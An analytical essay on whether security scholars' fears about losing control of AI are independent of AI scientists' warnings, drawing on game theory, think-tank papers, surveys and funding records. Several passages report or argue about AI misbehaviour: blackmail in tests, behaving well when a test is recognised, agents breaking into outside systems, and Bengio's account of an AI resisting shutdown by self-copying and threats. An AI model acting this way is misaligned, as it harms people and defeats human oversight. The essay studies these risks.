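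Their first reason is that rivals who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, and their third is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower democratic institutions at home. Their second reason is loss of control. They take no position on how likely that is, but argue that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They add that superintelligence could confer a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up, and that in theory developers are also most likely to lose control when growth is fast.

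They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one state's illustrative payoffs in each game, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| The state's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Trust dilemma, rival restrains | Trust dilemma, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

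In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so a state can't rely on its rival's promise of restraint unless breaking it would be punished. In the trust dilemma, a state does best to restrain itself if its rival does the same. If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint has an expected value of 4p + (1 − p) and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), so a state does better to restrain itself whenever p is above one half. Inspections could then prevent a race just by reassuring each side that the other is restraining itself.

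Katzke and Futerman can show that the danger exists without estimating it, but which of the two games states are playing depends on its size. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, victory in the race 10, defeat −90 and loss of control −100, and let q be the probability that the winner loses control. A state that races alone can expect 10(1 − q) − 100q. This is better than restraint if q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If states care almost entirely about survival, so that victory is worth only 1, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. The risks of war and of concentrated power would lower the threshold further, which is presumably why they can leave q open. The argument need not persuade a government that wants dominance and thinks loss of control very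 unlikely.

Their optimism about inspection is harder to accept. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which inspection regimes have worked before. Vaynman and Volpe judged AI by almost the same two tests and put it in the dead zone. The disagreement is over whether a state would build superintelligence in a special facility, as it would enrich uranium, or whether superintelligence would emerge from companies and data centres that serve ordinary customers. The most capable systems so far have come from companies that sell them to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

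Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, which has also published his work on planning for existential risk from AI, and Futerman is at the University of Oxford. Neither affiliation identifies its holder as an IR scholar. They draw on the strategist Thomas Schelling for deterrence and the political scientist Robert Jervis for what states want, but they cite Bostrom on superintelligence and Bengio as one of those who want international cooperation. Their paper shows how people already concerned about AI use IR theory, so it should not count as the judgment of IR scholars. Its argument about incentives can still be sound, and anyone can check the steps. The argument would support the political premise if governments came to believe that their rivals were racing.

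RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated crisis based on the same premise. Players acted as the senior officials of the US National Security Council after rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. They had to diagnose the attack, discuss what to do and advise the president. RAND ran the scenario four times and compiled the issues that came up repeatedly. A footnote in RAND's full report stipulates that the AI controls robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. Such an exercise can reveal where officials might hesitate or misunderstand one another, but it provides no evidence about how likely such an attack is, because the organisers wrote the attack into the script.

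### Misalignment in military systems

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came closest to assessing the technical premise in *Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu on what misalignment would mean for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The paper begins by distinguishing misaligned systems from merely unreliable ones. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi missile through, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace and correct such a fault. But if a targeting system has learned to pick out the wrong targets, improving its abilities may only make it better at finding them. It may also look sound until conditions change, like the agent that went to the coin's usual spot.

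The three report no experiments of their own. Their evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and research groups such as Apollo Research and Palisade Research. Unlike most of the scholars in the previous section, they weigh that evidence. They concede, for instance, that critics had reasonably called Anthropic's blackmail scenario unrealistic, and they note that models have behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. They answer that a failure in a contrived test still limits how far a developer can vouch for the model elsewhere.

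They then give a reason why tests may understate the problem. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Artificial settings can therefore mislead in both directions, as a model may misbehave because the situation is contrived or behave well because it recognises a test.

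Someone who trusts this reading still learns little from it that she could not have learned from Anthropic's own reports or from Uuk and colleagues' review, just as the third reader of the same experiments added almost nothing in the earlier example. Withers, Kim and Chiu could catch a misinterpretation of the experiments, but not a hidden flaw in them. They seem aware of this, since they want the government to be able to evaluate models without relying solely on developers' claims.

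Their most original suggestion is that misalignment may be more likely in military systems than in civilian ones. War constantly produces situations that training did not cover, and enemies will try to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but armed forces need systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force, but only when authorised. The three also point to evidence that stories about misbehaving AI in the training data can influence a model's behaviour, which may matter for military systems because many stories feature machines that turn on their operators. This is the kind of contribution one would hope for from defence experts, but it remains a hypothesis, and CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether a military setting makes models behave worse.

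The paper has firmer evidence for the political premise. It quotes the US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026, in which the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department is therefore willing to tolerate some misalignment for the sake of speed. This doesn't mean it would tolerate a system it could not shut down, but the pressure to put speed ahead of alignment is clear without relying on AI scientists.

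RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also relies on other people's experiments. It takes its warning signs, including deception and self-preservation, from researchers who study AI models. It reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best signs that one is coming. RAND is right to plan for an emergency whose probability nobody knows, but the plan is not evidence that the emergency will happen.

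One of CNAS's recommendations would produce new evidence. It wants national security agencies to run exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model, with the same access to e-mail or code that the real model would have, and looks for ways to do harm without being caught. Because the exercises would assume misalignment, they could not show how often it occurs. But they would test whether people could control a misaligned system, and the agencies have a good deal of relevant experience from hunting for spies among their own staff.

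## What surveys of security professionals and scholars show

A survey can reach scholars and officials who have never written about AI. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank that published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, surveyed 111 American national security professionals. It asked them, among other things, how likely AI is to escape human control.

### Who answered

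Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues report in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that IST sent 350 invitations and that 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July, a response rate of 32 per cent. IST recruited participants through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. It offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes.

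Most respondents were practitioners. Some 87 per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The others were academics, researchers and technologists, some of whom specialise in AI. IST has not published separate results on loss of control for any of these groups, so the survey gives no figure for IR scholars.

More than 93 per cent of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. They presumably know more about AI than most officials do, and have heard more of the scientists' warnings. Sceptics also had little reason to spend 50 minutes on the questions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which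 published the pause letter in 2023, was a supporter of and partner in the survey.

### What the 33 per cent means

IST asked for the probability that AI "operates outside human control within ten years". The median answer was 33 per cent, and about 87 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. They disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 15 per cent or less and a quarter giving 75 per cent or more.

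The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports this result differently: "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years." That would mean that a third of respondents expected it, but 33 per cent is the median probability that respondents gave. The published figures do not show how many thought the scenario more likely than not. The share must be between a quarter and a half, since the median was 33 per cent and a quarter of respondents gave at least 75 per cent.

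At the launch event, the report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, went further. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". At least half of them gave it a probability of one third or less, and their estimates were spread across almost the whole scale, so her remark on its own wrongly suggests a consensus.

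It is also unclear how respondents understood the question. The press release describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is close to Bengio and colleagues' definition. The report's account of the question omits that phrase, and the report does not include the questionnaire. Without the phrase, the question could cover an AI agent that temporarily escapes a test environment.

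Respondents' answers about catastrophe suggest that many had something milder than a permanent loss of control in mind. When asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, 40 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 10 per cent. Most of the others chose a lower range, and a majority of respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Suppose a respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but less than 5 per cent to the catastrophe. That respondent would have to think that at least 85 per cent of such losses of control would kill fewer than 10 million people. This view is coherent, but it is easier to hold if "outside human control" includes temporary escapes or officials relying too heavily on AI. Some 39 per cent of respondents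 ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the three greatest threats from AI to national security, and several described loss of control in their comments as a slow erosion of oversight, which Bengio and colleagues would call passive loss of control.

Including the people who didn't respond could also change the result. Even if all 111 respondents answered this question, those who gave at least 10 per cent would make up only 28 per cent of the 350 people IST invited. If everyone who didn't respond would have given less than 10 per cent, the median for all 350 would be below 10 per cent instead of 33. That assumption is extreme, because many of them were probably busy, but the survey cannot rule out a much lower median even among IST's own contacts.

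### The 61 per cent

IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers both to this question and when asked to estimate the risk, 61 per cent put the risk at or above the limit they had set. This finding received the most attention.

That is 34 people, or 31 per cent of the full sample. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan attribute this view to "a majority of respondents", but that majority excludes the 55 people who did not give definite answers to both questions. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for their estimate and their limit, so their estimates may be slightly below their limits. The other 25 put the risk clearly above their limit.

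The comparison depends as much on values as on beliefs. About a third of those who answered the question about limits set theirs below 1 per cent, so someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent could easily think it exceeds her own limit. Twelve per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more.

The catastrophe question was also broader than loss of control. It asked about any catastrophe that AI causes, which would presumably include a plague that terrorists engineered with AI's help. Many respondents may have had such a case in mind, because 72 per cent ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. At the launch event, however, Tkeshelashvili described the result as concerning the risk of humans losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe.

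One question in the cybersecurity section came closer to the technical premise. IST asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered this section. About 28 per cent were somewhat confident and nobody was highly confident, while 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group (48 per cent) said it depended entirely on how the system was built. These respondents may well have evidence of their own, since many of them know how hard it is to remove an intruder from a network. But they were asked about a system that had already exceeded its limits, not how often this would happen.

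### What respondents say about their own community

The published findings don't cover where respondents got their beliefs, but some respondents commented on how their colleagues learn about AI. Their comments suggest that the field's beliefs may not be independent evidence. One complained of "dependence on industry voices, no independent capacity for evaluation". Others wrote that the policy community is poorly equipped to separate hype from technical fact, and that the government has no reliable way to test the most advanced systems itself.

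If they are right, most national security professionals cannot assess the technical premise and have to rely on what companies and AI researchers tell them, though the respondents might make an exception for themselves. Even so, several respondents accused companies of manipulating the definition of AGI to attract investment, and a few rejected AGI as a basis for policy altogether. Like Coady's judge of forecasters, these respondents were judging their sources, but mostly on claims about how capable AI will become, not on whether people can control it.

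Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see signs of independent judgment in the respondents' AGI forecasts. The median respondent expected AGI-like systems by 2032, close to the predictions of professional forecasters. The researchers infer that the recent leap in AI's abilities is large enough for different groups to notice. But the professional forecasts are public, and people who work on AI policy have very likely read some of them. The respondents could therefore have reached a similar date either by judging the technology for themselves or by adopting somebody else's forecast. IST would have had to ask which forecasts they had seen to distinguish between these explanations.

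### The missing poll of IR faculty

The obvious source of IR scholars' opinions is the Teaching, Research, and International Policy project (TRIP) at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Two or three times a year, it tries to contact every IR scholar in the United States, defined as anyone in a political science department or professional school who teaches or studies issues that cross borders. TRIP has data on the rank, gender and type of university of the people it contacts, so it can check how far those who reply differ from those who don't. IST could not do this with its sample.

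No poll appears to have measured what IR academics as a group think about loss of control of AI. *TRIP Snap Poll 19 Report* (2024), by Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, gives the answers of 733 of 5,146 scholars to questions about Russian nuclear weapons, Gaza and tariffs on electric cars. The scholars also rated the importance of nine foreign policy issues in the coming presidential election, and AI was not on the list, although the pause letter was more than a year old. *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report* (2025), by Peterson, Powers and Tierney, gives the answers of 726 of 5,332 scholars in spring 2025 and also has no question about AI. Other TRIP polls since 2023 have covered unrest in Russia, the American election and conflicts involving Iran.

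This gap seriously weakens any claim that the field is worried. Neither the scholars discussed earlier nor IST's contacts can represent the roughly 5,000 academics who teach and study international relations in the United States. Most of those academics may have no opinion about the technical premise.

The 2025 poll shows how numbers like IST's can mislead. Peterson and colleagues asked roughly half the scholars whether China would use military force against Taiwan in the next year, with yes, no and don't know as options. They asked the other half how likely this was on a scale of 0 to 100. In the first group 5 per cent said yes, and in the second the average answer was 30. Both results can be accurate, because someone who gives a 30 per cent chance of an attack will usually say no when asked to choose. But a headline saying that 30 per cent of scholars expected an attack would have overstated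 the share who said yes sixfold, and IST's press release makes the same kind of mistake.

### AI researchers disagree as well

Surveys of AI researchers show which views scholars would be adopting if they followed the whole field and not just its best-known members. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent of answers, and the alignment and control of AI for 4.0 per cent. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1) were all more common.

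Karanam concludes that extinction worries only a small fraction of the field. It is the greatest worry of only a small fraction, but that doesn't show that the others think the danger is unreal. A researcher who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI in 2050 may still worry most about fake videos today. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers and asked directly for probabilities. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

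IST's 33 per cent and Karanam's 3.4 per cent measure different things, so they do not show that security professionals are ten times as worried as the people who build AI. IST's figure is the median probability respondents gave to a scenario it described to them, while Karanam's is the share of people who thought of a danger without prompting and put it first. In IST's open comments, too, only what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a smaller group raised misalignment and loss of control.

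Both surveys of researchers show that the field is divided. A scholar who takes her view from Hinton and Bengio is therefore following a selected part of it. Suppose that 400 researchers in a field of 1,000 put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the other 600 put it at 1 per cent. The average is 8.6 per cent, but ten scholars who hear only from the 400 will defer to them and all say 20 per cent. The public is likely to hear from the 400, because people who see no emergency rarely sign open letters about one.

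Scholars might still do better to follow a few famous AI researchers than the field's average opinion. Most AI researchers don't study whether AI can escape control, and an expert on compressing images may know little more about it than a political scientist does. Hinton and Bengio have thought about the question for years. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. A scholar therefore can't choose whom to follow by eminence alone, and her choice of Hinton and Bengio over LeCun is evidence only if she compared their arguments.

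### Why a survey of beliefs cannot show independence

Suppose TRIP did ask, and 60 per cent of a large sample of IR scholars endorsed the technical premise. In the earlier example, an assessor endorses the premise with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, while a copier endorses it with probability 0.8 in either case. We would expect the 60 per cent result if every scholar were an assessor and the premise were true, but also if three fifths of the scholars were copiers, the rest assessors, and the premise false, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

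An observer who assumed that all 100 respondents were independent assessors would find 60 endorsements overwhelming, and would multiply her odds that the premise is true by 2^60 × (4/7)^40, or about 200 million. An observer who had no idea how many were copiers could learn almost nothing from the same result. A larger sample would not help her, because it would only make the 60 per cent figure more precise.

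To separate the two cases, a survey has to ask how people reached their views. The table lists four questions that would help.

| Question | Answer that suggests deference | Why the answer might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence has changed your estimate most? | "Leading scientists are worried." | Someone who knows the experiments well may give a short answer to save time. |
| Which people and publications influenced you? | The same few names that most others give | People forget conversations and prefer to name respectable sources. |
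| When did your estimate last change a lot, and what had happened? | Spring 2023, after the public warnings | People tend to date a gradual change to an event they remember. |
| What would your estimate be if Hinton and Bengio announced that they had been wrong? | A much lower one | People may not know, or like to admit, how much they rely on others. |

The last question is the most direct. If a scholar's estimate would fall from 30 per cent to 5, nearly all of it rests on testimony the observer has already counted. If it would fall only to 25, the scholar has other reasons, which the observer could then ask about. *AI and the Next Global Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire for experts, has a section on what would shift respondents' estimates, so questions of this type are practical. Interviewing the same people every year would avoid the memory problem in the third row.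 IST could start by returning to its 111 respondents, who answered before several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems.

Surveys should also have separate questions for the two premises. IST's question about AI outside human control combines them. A respondent who puts the probability of the technical premise at 37 per cent, and the probability that states and companies fail if it is true at 90 per cent, will answer 33 per cent. So will a respondent who puts the technical premise at 90 per cent and the political one at 37. An observer who relies on computer scientists for the technical premise and on security professionals for the political one needs only the respondents' political estimates, which she cannot recover from the answer of 33. If she puts the technical premise at 20 per cent, combining it with the first respondent's political estimate gives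 18 per cent, and combining it with the second's gives about 7.

### Two ways to measure dependence

Self-reports have limits, but researchers can also test for deference by experiment, as TRIP has done on another subject. In the 2024 poll, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues divided the scholars into groups and described the same plan to raise the tariff on Chinese electric cars above 100 per cent. Support was 28 per cent when they attributed the plan to "the U.S.", 39 per cent when they attributed it to President Biden and 22 per cent when they attributed it to Donald Trump. About two thirds of the scholars were Democrats.

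The name affected the scholars' opinions on trade policy, a subject much closer to their expertise than neural networks. It had less effect on their factual expectations. About 66 per cent of the Biden group and 73 per cent of the Trump group thought the tariff would raise the cost of electric cars in the United States, a difference that could be due to chance. Supporting a policy because of who will carry it out can also be reasonable. So the result doesn't show that scholars defer on questions of fact, but TRIP could use the same design to test whether they do.

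One group would read a neutral description of loss of control and give an estimate. A second would first read that Hinton and Bengio had warned of it, and a third that only 3.4 per cent of answers from AI researchers had named existential risk as the greatest worry. The reminder about Hinton would probably change little, because most scholars have already heard his warning and may have taken account of it years ago. Similar estimates in the first two groups would therefore not show independence. The third group would be more informative, since fewer scholars know how divided AI researchers are. If its estimates were much lower than the first group's, scholars had probably been relying on what they took to be the opinion of the whole field.

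Neither method produces r, the correlation between people's errors, which the earlier formula needs. To estimate r, researchers would have to ask questions whose answers later become known. They could give IR scholars and AI researchers descriptions of 50 planned experiments, such as a test of how often a new model resists shutdown, and ask both groups to predict the results. After the experiments, they could calculate how often the two groups had been wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff helped write IST's report, has the skills to run such a study.

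The less the scholars' errors correlated with those of the AI researchers, the more evidence their agreement about the technical premise would add, provided that the scholars were not much less accurate. This test is limited because it measures errors about experiments that take months. The two groups could make different mistakes about next year's models and still make the same mistake about machines that nobody has built.

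## Timing, contacts and funding

No published survey appears to have asked security scholars where they got their views on loss of control. That leaves circumstantial evidence about when they began to write about it, whom they met and who paid them. Such evidence can show that influence was possible, but more is needed to show that it happened, and still more to show that it made anyone's judgment worse.

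### Accidents in 2018, misaligned machines in 2022

Scholars who were already worried in 2018 cannot have become worried because of the pause letter or Hinton's resignation, which came in 2023. The best-known early warning in security circles is CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. It is about "managing loss of control" of new military technology, and "loss of control" is the phrase now in dispute. Danzig predicts that the national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

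Danzig did not have rebellious machines in mind. He expects accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are behaviours that nobody designed and that arise when complicated systems interact. His argument covers synthetic biology as well as AI, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The US military seeks technological superiority because it strengthens deterrence.
2. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks, but it does nothing to prevent accidents.
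3. Other countries soon acquire the same technologies, often with less money and attention for safety.
4. The pursuit of superiority therefore makes accidents more likely, even if it makes attacks less likely.

Danzig also thinks that keeping a human "in the loop" does little good, and less over time. In a 2018 interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, he said that the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart, but the technologies are so opaque that "there's a limit to our understanding".

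Other writers on security and governance before 2023 also considered accidents. Maas's *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) applied to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are to be expected in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021) described how machine-learning systems might malfunction. A short paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), which educates American intelligence officers, appears to date from 1 March 2023, three weeks before the pause letter. It attributes Twitter's harms to people's failure to foresee the effects of technology, and denies that the technology had any "intent to harm".

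Anyone who searched old documents for "loss of control" would therefore count Danzig as early support for a claim he did not make. His prediction could come true even if every AI system had exactly the goals its developers wanted. But his work does offer independent evidence for the political premise. He reasons from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, which a former Navy Secretary probably knows better than most computer scientists do. If large organisations regularly lose control of complex technology, they will also find it harder to contain a misaligned AI.

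At least one early paper by security researchers did address misaligned AI. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), written at the National Intelligence University, discusses agents that seek power or pursue the wrong goals. It dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. It distinguishes systems that misinterpret the objective people give them from systems that develop their own objective in training. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey also asked experts in government and the private sector to rate the impact and likelihood of dozens of possible developments, and reported increased concern about alignment failures.

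The ideas, however, came from AI researchers. Kilian and colleagues cite Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. They also describe game-playing agents that pursue points at the expense of the game's purpose, and credit a 2016 source by "Dario", evidently Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. Russell later signed the pause letter, and Amodei signed the statement on extinction. So although the paper did not draw on the warnings of 2023, it drew a good deal on people who later issued them.

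Some deference was also quite open before 2023. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) divided the problem of superintelligence into six questions, such as whether anyone can build it and whether it would turn out malevolent. He wrote that "all we can do is listen to the experts as they make educated guesses".

In these few works, the writers who reasoned from their own fields warned of accidents, and the writers who warned of misaligned machines had learned about them from AI researchers. A larger search could turn up exceptions, but it should check what writers meant by losing control and not just count how often they used the phrase. *Off Target*, a 2026 CNAS paper, is about misalignment and relies on experiments by AI companies and research groups. Someone who counted only the words would find eight years of steady concern at this one think tank and miss that both the danger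 and the source of the evidence had changed.

### The spring of 2023

Suppose somebody did count and found that security scholars wrote far more about loss of control after March 2023 than before. The scholars might have been deferring to the famous signatories, but they might equally have tried ChatGPT and been alarmed by it, as the signatories had.

The dates are too close together to show whether an article was a response to the new models or to the public warnings about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the pause letter came eight days later. If an article takes six to eighteen months from first idea to print, one published in January 2024 could have begun at any time from July 2022 to July 2023. That period includes both releases, the letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction.

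The signatories were reacting to the new models. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, says that these "once-marginal questions" captured public attention after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that the controversy that followed led the Future of Life Institute to publish the letter. The releases might therefore have worried scholars directly, through the letter, or both.

The scholars' concern would not be much stronger evidence for an observer if it came by the direct route, even though that route involves no deference. ChatGPT showed that AI was more capable than many people had thought, which bears on one part of the technical premise, but it showed much less about whether future systems will be misaligned or hard to control. The observer has presumably used ChatGPT or read about it, and has already taken its abilities into account. If she raises her estimate again because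 it impressed a political scientist, she counts the same evidence twice.

The timing would be more informative if a famous warning had come with no new model released for months before or after it. A jump after such a warning would suggest that scholars were deferring to it.

### Appeals to political scientists and officials

Bengio took his concerns directly to political scientists in October 2023, when he published *AI and Catastrophic Risk* in the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly that many of them read. He warned that "rogue AIs", powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not anyone intended the result, could threaten democracy and geopolitical stability. He proposed an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI.

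Bengio also gave readers reasons to be cautious about what AI researchers and people in the industry say. He wrote that Yann LeCun had publicly disagreed, that AI researchers hold a range of views, that commercial interests may affect what people in the industry believe, and that researchers like himself find it hard to accept that their life's work might do serious harm. A political scientist who read the article and then wrote that "AI scientists agree" on the danger would have been deferring to a claim Bengio did not make.

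He later addressed national security officials in a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, which he wrote after OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, lists four threats: adversaries who use AI, damage to democratic processes, a dangerous concentration of power, and "loss of human control to rogue AIs". His reasoning about the last goes like this:

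1. By instrumental convergence, almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running.
2. People would want to turn off a machine that put its own survival first, so it would gain by making that difficult, for example by copying itself across the internet.
3. It would also gain by influencing people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks.
4. Once it no longer needed people, perhaps because robots could do the manufacturing, it would gain by eliminating them.

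A reader can examine this argument without knowing how to train neural networks. The fourth step depends on robots, as RAND's extinction study also found when it examined how an AI could do without human maintainers. The first step describes what would be useful to an agent with a long-term goal, but doesn't establish whether developers will build such agents or how strongly they would pursue their goals. So Bengio gave his audience the chance to test his reasons, which is what Goldman asks of a useful second opinion, but the paper does not show whether anybody did.

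The audience was mixed. The Aspen Strategy Group (2018) listed former officials such as Ash Carter and Tom Donilon alongside scholars such as Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins and Peter Feaver of Duke. That list is a poor guide to who read Bengio's paper, because Carter and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who was also on it, had died before he wrote it. At most, it shows that a computer scientist can use the group to put his case to professors and former cabinet members at the same time.

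An error in Bengio's paper suggests a way to look for copying. The paper describes CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency as non-governmental. Both are intergovernmental organisations, founded and governed by states, and anyone who teaches international relations would notice the mistake. Suppose a security article proposing a "CERN for AI" made the same mistake. Suppose also that a fifth of writers who lean heavily on Bengio's paper would repeat it, and that only one in a hundred others would make it unaided. An observer who had put the chance that the writer leaned on the paper at 50 per cent would raise it to 95 per cent. If the article described CERN correctly, she would lower it only to 45 per cent. Examiners detect cheating in the same way, because shared wrong answers are much stronger evidence of copying than shared right ones. No published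 study appears to have compared security scholars' texts with the computer scientists' to look for shared errors.

### Executives who write like strategists

Technologists have also borrowed from security scholars. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the language of nuclear strategy throughout *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers. They propose a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as nuclear states have expected retaliation.

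Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are not IR scholars. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper lists loss of control among the threats and cites Hinton and Bengio. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for evidence that nuclear strategists had become worried about AI, because it is written in their style.

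The political premise originated with the strategists and the executives followed them, which reverses the usual roles. If Hendrycks and colleagues agree with an IR scholar that rivals would attack an AI project that threatened their deterrent, an observer who already knows the scholar's view should give that agreement little extra weight, for the same reason that she gives little to a scholar who repeats Hinton on neural networks.

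Technologists may also have influenced which questions security scholars work on. In September 2025, six months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Karl Mueller's paper in the volume by Perry World House and RAND discussed how to prevent attacks on AGI projects. He sorts the options into defending the facilities, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These categories come from deterrence theory, not from AI executives. But without the executives and their companies, he would probably not have been writing about attacks on data centres. Influence on a scholar's choice of subject reduces the value of the scholar's opinion much less than influence on the conclusions would.

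The editors of that volume wanted more contact and write that the papers should help with "strengthening ties across intellectual communities interested in AI and international security". Wright's argument about autonomous experts implies that such ties could spread mistakes or correct them. Either way, they will make it harder for outsiders to tell which community an idea came from.

### Who paid, and for what

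RAND discloses that it funds its side of the same volume, the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, with income from its own operations and gifts that eight named donors made or recommended, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND says donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

Some of the eight donors are closely linked. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on what it calls global catastrophic risks, recommended grants that Good Ventures then made. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and supported the IST survey. The institute also paid for the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on how several global risks might combine. The report carries the usual statement that its authors' views are their own. A few donors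 who were already worried about AI have thus supported several of the publications in which security experts discuss it.

RAND's statement is believable, though limited in scope. The editors printed the papers as submitted, apart from formatting and light editing, and did not impose a definition of AGI. The papers also disagree with one another. Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race to AGI, a conclusion that donors afraid of losing control of it would be unlikely to dictate.

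But the statement covers only findings and recommendations. RAND and Perry World House commissioned the papers, so they chose both the question and the people to answer it. Donors can strongly influence a field by funding some questions and not others, even if every answer is honest.

Danzig's case is the best documented, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding his work. In 2017 it recommended $260,000 for CNAS so that he could revise and publish an "already-drafted manuscript", hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Its main reason was "broad alignment" with many of his concerns. It also thought his national security experience made him a particularly good person to spread this type of message. When it later recommended a renewal, Open Philanthropy wrote that the 2017 grant had allowed him to produce *Technology Roulette*.

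CNAS later received more grants. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* gives the date of the renewal. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* covers a smaller grant for the analyst Paul Scharre, and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* covers the largest grant.

| What the grant to CNAS supported | Date | Amount |
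|---|---|---|
| Danzig's manuscript, workshop and speeches | August 2017 | $260,000 |
| Danzig's further outreach, including to leaders abroad | September 2018 | $400,352 |
| Scharre's projects on AI and security | October 2020 | $116,744 |
| Three years of work on AI policy and governance | By April 2024 | $5,149,398 |

With the first grant, the funder seems to have chosen a writer who already agreed with it. Danzig had drafted his manuscript before the money came, so his concern about accidents did not come from the funder. But the grant did pay him to revise the manuscript, and only comparing the 2017 draft with the published report would show whether the revisions moved it closer to the funder's views. The renewal raises a different problem, because a writer who hopes for a second grant has some reason to stick to the message that won the first, even if nobody asks him to. There is no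 sign that Danzig did this, but the renewal alone can't show whether he did.

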